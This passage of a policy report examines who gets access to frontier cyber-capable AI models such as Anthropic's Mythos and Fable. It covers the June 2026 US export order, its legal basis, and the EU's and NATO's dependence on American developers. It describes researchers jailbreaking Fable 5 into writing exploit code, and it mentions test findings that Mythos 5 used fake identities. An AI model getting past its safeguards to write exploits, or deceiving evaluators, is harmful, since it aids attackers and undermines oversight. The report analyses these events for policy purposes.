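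For this to work, the vendor must still support the product, and customers must be able to receive the update and must install it. In infrastructure, at least one of these conditions is often not met. A pump controller can outlast the company that made it, leaving nobody to write a patch. A utility that can stop its equipment only once a year will run for months with a flaw that the patch has made public.

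The argument does not apply to software without an outside vendor. A grid company's own control programs, a European bank's old ledger system and a health records system written for one ministry will get no patches from Microsoft or Cisco. If nobody with access to the model has both the code and permission to examine it, the flaws remain. Lower-income countries with few participants are especially exposed, because the foreign companies in Glasswing can help them only with shared products.

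Anthropic said in October that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities, but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of critical infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

The infrastructure programme that Anthropic started that month reaches operators another way, through partners that include security firms and consultancies such as Dragos and Accenture. These firms work on their customers' own systems, so they can examine a bespoke control program that no vendor will ever patch. But the programme can help only operators that can call on such a firm. Sabin noted that Anthropic had not specified who would pay for the computing. It was also unclear how the partners would test and install repairs without interrupting the supply of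 power or water.

### A company's authority to choose

Some critics object less to the principle used to choose participants than to a company choosing that principle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* describes Glasswing as an "elite and limited commercial consortium" that conspicuously excludes Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Anthropic's decisions affect the security of countries whose citizens have no influence over the company. It also has a financial interest in the outcome. According to the Financial Times, it filed to sell shares to the public the day before it announced the June expansion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

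The best argument for Anthropic choosing the participants itself is speed. It had partners at work on the day it announced the project and quadrupled their number within eight weeks. The United Nations took five years, from 2019 to 2024, to negotiate a convention on cybercrime, which states then still had to ratify. Anthropic estimated that rivals would catch up within about a year, so a treaty body would have started choosing participants long after the advantage had gone. Withholding the model from everyone until governments agreed would have left thousands of serious flaws in place for the next capable model to find.

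This argument is a convincing defence of what Anthropic did in April, but a less convincing reason for the company to keep choosing participants alone or to say so little about how it chooses them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a published list of participants to decide whose accounts to steal. But Anthropic could name the eligible countries, explain how it estimates the number of people at risk and tell refused applicants why it refused them, without waiting for a treaty. It briefly published general reasons for refusal in October, so it evidently did not consider them too dangerous to reveal.

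Competition limits Anthropic's power to some extent. An applicant that the company rejects can try OpenAI, which by June had offered a model of similar ability to a larger group. But OpenAI is also a private American company that sets its own admission rules.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. By December the US government was the only outside party with a published role in Anthropic's admissions. A German power company that wants the highest tier therefore needs approval from Anthropic, which consults the US government but has no stated duty to consult the German government.

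## US legal control over foreign access

The US government can also restrict foreign access by law. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the requirement but kept the right to bring it back.

### How export law can reach a model that stays in the United States

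The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules on exporting items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid.

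An ordinary export takes a controlled item out of the United States. A re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it to a new user, or puts it to a new use, within the same foreign country. A deemed export occurs when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national within the United States. For example, if a chip designer in Texas shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under these rules.

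Customers use Mythos 5 over the internet. A bank engineer in Osaka sends a prompt and gets text back, but the model stays on the server, so it is not obvious that anyone has exported anything. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things Commerce might be controlling in such a case: the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the running model.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it up, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Weights fit the definition of technology best. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

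Outputs could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify. But on this theory Commerce would have to identify the controlled items that the outputs help someone build, and it identified none.

In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce took the broadest view and, for the first time, treated access itself as a "release" of the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS still had all three on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to a technology is not in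 itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Commerce would most likely reply that access to a model is more like a transfer of the technology if users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering a program's source code, which a programmer writes, from its object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can do this with effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation is laborious too, so it is hard to see why the mere possibility of it should turn access into a release.

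Commerce cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But Commerce used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners, which the firm calls unprecedented.

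The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It had not previously used one to control access to an AI model. A Biden administration rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

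No court has decided whether Commerce's legal theory was right. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to the law firm that represented it (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce can therefore use the same theory again.

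### From launch to reversal

Like their later versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying system, with stronger safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

| Date (2026) | Event | Fable 5 customers | Mythos 5 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
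| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of approved organisations | None | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | None until the next day | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | The same US organisations, with others to follow |

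The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Checking users' passports would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many requests come from other software, such as a coding tool or a sales platform that automatically sends data to the model. A US company with an Anthropic contract might have contractors in Poland who use the model through an internal tool, perhaps without knowing which model it is.

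The order named only the two new models, so some Glasswing members could keep using the older Mythos Preview, as Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported, although ENISA lost its access. Participants with the older model could keep looking for flaws during the shutdown, but those waiting for Mythos 5 had to wait longer.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

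Four days later Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), which quotes the letter, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use of the models, and work with officials on how to release current and future models. Commerce can restore the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

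### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Commerce gave Anthropic no details of its concern in the first letter. An administration official told reporters that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. According to the official, quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

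Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases by every leading developer. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

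Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. The technique came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

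The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The official was talking about Mythos and Anthropic was talking about Fable, but the models share the same core, and a way around the safeguards mattered most for Fable because anyone could use it. The government may also have asked Anthropic to withdraw the model while describing the evidence only verbally. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

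They disagreed mainly about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it does not show what a more skilled attacker might have achieved with Fable. Anthropic also reported that Commerce's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the flaw in the original safeguards was hardly an emergency. The new safeguards block Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but they also interrupt more harmless coding work.

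More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the order in an open letter. According to Baran, they argued that the blanket ban was hampering legitimate defensive research. The government had not mentioned in its explanation that the shutdown also stopped people who were using the models to find and repair flaws.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. The government could therefore cut off all foreign users with less internal scrutiny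 than a single licence application receives.

### The case for controlling access by nationality

A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so the government needs another reason to treat foreigners differently. The case for different treatment depends on assuming that the capability is scarce, that foreign access makes leaks more likely, and that nationality is a good predictor of who might leak it.

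A ban achieves little if foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere. In June, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting Mythos therefore withheld something rare, but what Amazon had obtained from Fable was available elsewhere, if Anthropic's tests were right. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards substitutes and encourage other countries to develop them. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

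Supporters of the control can reply that it only needs to give the United States more time. The official who explained the order wanted a few weeks, which the country could use to repair its most exposed systems. But defenders abroad lose the same weeks, and many of them look after software that Americans also use. The argument from scarcity can justify a short pause more easily than a lasting ban.

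The worry about leaks also has some precedent. Reinsch argues that if the United States exports a technology widely, some of it will reach China and Russia, because sellers check their customers poorly or criminals divert the goods. According to Semafor, US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecoms company.

American users can also leak access, and a stolen login is as useful to a thief whether it belongs to an engineer in Ohio or in Spain. A model on a server is also easier to control than exported night-vision goggles, because the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. The strongest argument for treating foreign participants differently is that US authorities can search premises, question staff and prosecute offenders at home, but need another government's help to do so abroad. This is a good reason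 to impose stricter security conditions on foreign participants. Excluding them altogether would also require showing that the added risk outweighs the benefit of the flaws they would find and fix.

Restricting access by nationality is the weakest part of the case. Under the June order, a Canadian researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence, but a colleague from any country who had permanent residence did not. An American secretly working for a foreign intelligence service would not have needed one either. The order also treated Canada and China alike. Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

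One defence of the rule is that officials can check a person's passport but not their loyalty, and that some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad. This would support distinguishing between countries, as export law usually does, but not putting all foreigners in a single category.

Commerce soon began to vet organisations instead of judging individuals by nationality, although it approved only American organisations. Its exemption of 26 June let a Canadian employee of an approved US company use Mythos 5, but not an equally qualified Canadian at a company in Toronto. Vetting an organisation is more informative than checking a person's nationality, because officials can examine who owns the organisation, how well it protects its accounts and which governments could compel it to hand over access, and they could examine a company in Toronto in the same way.

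The legal scholar Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The order's scope supports his view, since Commerce did not distinguish between allies and rivals, and Americans lost access too. But an accidental cut-off does as much damage to a participant in an allied country as a deliberate one.

### Formal orders and informal requests

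Commerce's letter of 12 June was a formal order with a stated legal basis and penalties for disobedience, and an affected customer could challenge it in court. The government can also influence access through informal requests.

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, at first only to a few trusted partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this limited release, and called it a short-term step before a wider one in the coming weeks. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had also approved the partners.

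Sharing a list is different from having it approved, but OpenAI had little reason to keep a partner to whom officials objected, because Commerce had shut down Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier. Officials' objections could therefore have much the same result as the export order against Anthropic, without a new order. OpenAI later said that such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

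The government's official policy was voluntary cooperation. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It directs federal agencies to create a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" together for early access. The order explicitly avoids a licensing system, which Sacks had opposed because he thought it would favour the biggest laboratories.

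Both the US and British governments had reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, as an article from the think tank CEPA points out, but Commerce still restricted the model three days after launch. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may still decline to take part in the voluntary framework, but BIS might respond by limiting the dissemination of its model.

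Informal influence benefits both sides because it is quick, can be tailored to one model, and spares the developer a shutdown. For foreign applicants, it is harder to deal with than an order. If US officials object informally and OpenAI leaves a German company off a list, the company may never learn of the objection and has no decision to contest. Formal letters are only somewhat better, because they are also private. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained at the hearing that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies when it should be setting public rules for everyone.

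### Current rules for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

The legal requirement behind the June restriction ended completely, but reports differed on how much of the restriction survived the month. Baran described a complete withdrawal, S&P Global a partial reversal, and Bove wrote that both models were available again to their respective users. When Anthropic announced that the requirement had ended, it had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and was still in talks with the government about other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. From July, foreign partners were waiting for the outcome of those talks, although the law no longer required a licence.

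In late August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing's access to Mythos in collaboration with the US government. It gave priority to organisations that protected critically important infrastructure and met strict security requirements.

The newer models, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, have no publicly known licence requirement. The June order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. "Is informed" letters are private, so there could be a later one, but nothing in Anthropic's published rules suggests it. Anthropic offers both newer models through its Cyber Verification Program. It accepts national identity cards, which the United States does not issue, so it evidently expects applicants from abroad. Government red teams, which test their own side's defences by attacking them, can also apply for the middle tier, and the published criteria do not limit this to US agencies.

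Under the published rules, US officials still take part only in reviews for the highest tier, Specialized Access, for which Anthropic sets no target date. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. These rules therefore let a foreign power company use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work without a US government review, but a foreign team that wants to attempt the riskiest tests on a power grid needs one. Anthropic has not explained whether US officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

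Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could decide which technical features make a model dangerous, then place models with those features in an existing temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would know in advance which models concern the government, and foreign customers could plan accordingly.

Congress could also settle whether remote use counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items. BIS would still have to decide which models to control and for whom, so the bill alone would not cut anyone off. But foreign users and their American suppliers could no longer argue that BIS lacks power over remote access, which is their best legal argument against another order like the one in June.

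In the meantime, a foreign participant has to plan for its access to stop without notice. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every system that calls a frontier model, including automated ones, and to check whether their contracts and regulators allow them to switch to another model. If a utility buys Mythos as part of a security product, only the seller may know which systems call the model.

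## Allied governments that depend on access granted abroad

The best models for finding flaws all come from a few American companies, and the US government has power over all of them. Agencies in Brussels, London and Warsaw now use these models but don't control them. An agency that loses access to one can try to buy another, as a company can, but the US government would have power over any comparable replacement too.

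### Dependence and ordinary reliance

A government is dependent when it relies on a capability that another state or a foreign company can withdraw, downgrade or delay. Allied governments experienced all three in 2026. The distinction matters because a delay may come from slow negotiations, while the state or company can withdraw access just by sending a letter.

Governments that use a hosted model like Mythos depend on its developer more than they would on an ordinary supplier. They have no copy of the model, so work that relies on it stops when the developer closes their account, and perhaps only one other company sells anything as good. Most governments also run foreign operating systems, but if the maker went bankrupt, the installed copies would keep working while officials looked for a replacement.

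How much a government depends on access granted abroad varies with the task. It is dependent if finding a substitute would take longer than the work can be delayed. An agency that searches old code for flaws could pause for 18 days, the length of the US restriction in June, and lose little, but an agency using the same model to investigate an attack in progress could not.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

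The EU began pressing for access to Mythos in April, as soon as Anthropic announced it, but at first did not get it. The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Lucilla Sioli, who runs the European Commission's AI Office, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. The same month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

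Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less alarmed than some others at the hearing. He expected a painful few years but no "doomsday", and said companies were already repairing their software with the help of less sophisticated models.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to its Mythos model, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. News of the offer came out around 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model safely and how much Anthropic could see. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks covered how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

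Anthropic, an American company, relies on examining requests to detect misuse, but ENISA's requests could show it the weak points of EU institutions.

The US export order of 12 June stopped the process, and foreign partners still had to wait after Commerce withdrew it. On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which safeguards were active on ENISA's version, as The Next Web noted, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it resembled the one American partners used.

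### Offer or grant?

Reports differ on whether Anthropic had given ENISA access to its model in June, or had only agreed or offered to do so. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement to give the agency access. Techzine wrote in September that Anthropic had granted access three months earlier. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, described an offer.

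ENISA had been offered access but had not yet received it. An ENISA source told Pisonero Hernández at the time that access "has not yet been confirmed", and the agency's spokesperson told the Financial Times that the conditions were still under negotiation. Techzine describes months of argument over the nature and scope of the access. Reports that ENISA lost its access on 12 June are therefore imprecise, since it lost only the prospect of access.

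Washington's June export order was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the Commission's confirmation. For part of the remaining time, Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with US officials, and it was presumably also still arguing with the EU about terms for some of it. Nobody has published enough to show how long each took, so it is unclear how much of the delay to blame on Washington. If the terms took up most of the summer, a US promise never to repeat the June order would not have got ENISA the model much sooner.

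European law may also have played a part. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Officials said in May that they would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this threat influenced Anthropic.

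The powers would in any case have suited ENISA's purpose poorly. They entitle the Commission to examine a model for dangers, which is different from using it daily to search for software flaws. The strongest sanction is to restrict the model or remove it from the European market, which is a weak threat when Europe's complaint is that it cannot get the model. The Commission also has no power over the US Commerce Department, so a developer could face a European order to grant access to a model and an American order to refuse it.

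### Britain's early access and its interruption

In April, the British institute AISI was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, while ENISA did not have access to it. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It had earned that goodwill partly by finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which gave developers a chance to fix them.

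In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Two months earlier AISI had published findings on Mythos 5, including its use of fake identities in a cyber test. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that the company had neither explained the decision nor linked it to the findings. The sequence of events still invited suspicion that Anthropic was punishing an unwelcome result. Later that month *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either.

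Another explanation emerged in October, when *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. It is unclear when the reported block began or whether it accounts for the missing Mythos 5.1. AISI had access to at least OpenAI's models again by 1 December, when it published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

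Britain had early access but no legal right to it. The EU, which had legal powers from August, got access late. American officials could intervene in both cases. Losing a tester also harms the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

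### OpenAI's offers to the EU and NATO

OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's difficulties in Brussels. In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading OpenAI's discussions, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit flaws. He said the company had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend their institutions and utilities. LaCasse's headline calls this a grant too, although the article describes an offer.

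OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. Access to Mythos had come five months after Anthropic first announced it. Some of the difference is because Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available and had more to negotiate. Still, the OpenAI case shows that a European agency can start testing a powerful American model within days if the developer is willing and the US government does not object.

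*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reported that by November ENISA had gone beyond testing and used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use. Fixes were available for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for those institutions, had reviewed 27 software projects using models from several companies. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

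National agencies, including France's ANSSI and its counterparts in Germany and Poland, also have access through the Daybreak programme run by the American company OpenAI. CERT Polska, the Polish response team, used the models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on network equipment made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Polish researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real equipment. MikroTik published fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had already seen.

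NATO is the largest user that OpenAI has disclosed. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, OpenAI says it supplies NATO's core institutions through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). Those institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. This figure measures how much text went in and out of the models, so it is weak evidence that NATO's networks are safer, but it does suggest that the models have become part of routine work. The order in June deprived ENISA only of an offer of access, whereas a similar order today would interrupt work that NATO is already doing. It could also interrupt the wartime defence of civilian infrastructure in Ukraine, where the digital ministry uses Daybreak for that purpose.

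NATO reportedly gained a second supplier in June, when it joined Project Glasswing. The NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that data on usage and cost would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". Having two suppliers protects NATO if one raises its prices or withdraws a model, but both are American, so a single US order could cover both. NATO's best protection, which ENISA and the Polish response team can't count on, may be that the United States is a member and would be cutting off its own alliance.

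### The "trusted partners" scheme at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the US order. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the scheme might have offered a way around the new restrictions. Partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

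The leaders do not seem to have settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. If Washington approved whole countries, a government could bring in its hospitals and water companies without asking for each one, but American officials would have to trust that government's vetting. Approving companies would let the United States examine each user, but allied governments would have no say, and a utility might qualify while the agency responsible for protecting it did not.

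President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that the United States would benefit too, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But in their joint statement, the leaders commissioned work on a different subject, the effect of advanced AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

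The G7 does not appear to have put the scheme into effect. Commerce lifted its order two weeks after the summit, which removed the immediate reason for the scheme, and allies have since got access through separate arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June also uses the term "trusted partners", but an organisation can be a trusted partner under that order without any agreement between governments.

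### The EU Action Plan of July 2026

The EU's own response is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted on 7 July and also known as COM(2026) 577. The Commission complains in it that foreign companies often decide who gets the best models, without explaining their criteria. Three of its measures deal directly with access and testing:

| Measure | Due | Intended users | Main gap |
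|---|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate models | 2027 | Developers and the AI Office | No list of models or benchmarks |
| Blueprint for structured access | Last quarter of 2026 | Developers choosing European participants | Not binding |
| Secure testing platform | Last quarter of 2026 | Public authorities and infrastructure operators | Users must bring their own access |

The evaluation capacity would assess how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, preferably before release. The Commission wants it because most leading third-party evaluators are based outside the EU, and plans to invite organisations to set it up. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* notes that the Commission has not said which models the evaluators will examine or what benchmarks they will use.

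In the blueprint, the Commission and ENISA will set out which kinds of European organisation should get access, how to identify them and what security they need. It will also cover what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws a model. The blueprint will not bind developers. The Commission will separately explore whether member states could buy access jointly.

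ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to run the testing platform. Participants will be able to test models on simulated power grids or hospital networks. They will pay their own costs and use their own access credentials, which developers issue to their customers. A hospital without access to Mythos will therefore not get it through the platform.

In September the Commission and ENISA were still working on the blueprint and expected to have the platform ready by the end of 2026. Both are due by 31 December.

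Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) criticised the plan for offering mostly recommendations and relying on negotiated access to American models. The criticism about access is fair, since nothing in the plan obliges a developer to admit anyone. But the plan could still help a developer that finds foreign applicants hard to judge. If European authorities had already checked a Slovenian grid company's ownership and security, Anthropic would have less vetting to do and less reason to turn the company down.

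### Three remedies

Allies could ask for guaranteed access, for example through an agreement in which the United States promised not to cut off approved users without notice. Guaranteed access is the only remedy that would give them the best models now. The strongest argument for it is that Americans would benefit too, because they use software that European and Asian engineers maintain and their banks trade with European banks every day. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, made a similar point at Evian, saying that "our financial systems are interconnected".

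Such a guarantee would limit the United States' freedom to act when it suspects a leak. Allies would probably have to accept stricter security conditions, and perhaps American rules on which third countries they could work with. Countries outside the agreement could fall further behind, as Chatham House feared would happen under the G7 scheme. The guarantee might not be very reliable, given how often US policy changed in June alone. It also would not stop Anthropic from changing its own terms.

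The German Marshall Fund's article proposes a transatlantic working group where governments can settle disputes, built around a planned agreement between the EU and the United States to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. It argues that existing export control bodies have too many members and update their lists too slowly for AI. The best argument for such a forum is that the United States needs its allies too. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea supply essential equipment and parts for making advanced chips, so American controls on AI will not work well without them.

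A forum might have helped in June, because much of that dispute was about whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Specialists from several countries could have tested this within days. But a forum only helps if governments bring disputes to it before they act. The Commerce Department had bypassed even other US departments, so it seems unlikely to wait for a committee that includes the EU. A European forum would also not help Japan or South Korea unless they could join.

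The third option is for a government to run open-weight models on its own computers, where nobody abroad can switch them off. The government's code would not have to leave those computers, which would also have avoided ENISA's argument with Anthropic. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to reach a level similar to the frontier within 9 to 12 months, and noted that skilled security experts could get comparable results with existing models. By October, EU agencies were already testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro (2026).

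Attackers can download open-weight models on the same day as defenders, so a government that relies on them gives up the head start that makes early access valuable. It also depends on foreign developers for the next version, and a Chinese company could stop publishing its models as easily as an American one could close an account. Ofonagoro warns that agencies still have to test a locally installed model and control who uses it.

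A European model at the frontier would solve more of these problems, but the European Commission estimates that it would require hundreds of billions of euros, most of it from private investors. By the Commission's count, two of its main funding programmes include €200 million for AI-based cybersecurity and the security of AI. It argues for spending so much more because the gap will widen every year, leaving Europe with systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Full technological sovereignty is unachievable even according to the German Marshall Fund's article, which is sympathetic to European alternatives. The article's forecast is that Europe will move national security data to its own systems first and keep American technology for most commercial uses. France's domestic intelligence service has begun this shift by replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm.

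An open-weight model kept in reserve looks like the best value for the next year or two. An agency that lost American access could fall back on it, and de Vries's evidence suggests that weaker models still find many flaws worth fixing. To rely on it in an emergency, the agency would have to install it beforehand, run it on code that Mythos or GPT-6 Astra had already searched, and see what it missed. The agency would then know which tasks it could continue after a cut-off. It would still need American access for the others, and Washington might be more willing to promise 30 days' notice than to guarantee access permanently.

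## Who controls a finding and who is told first

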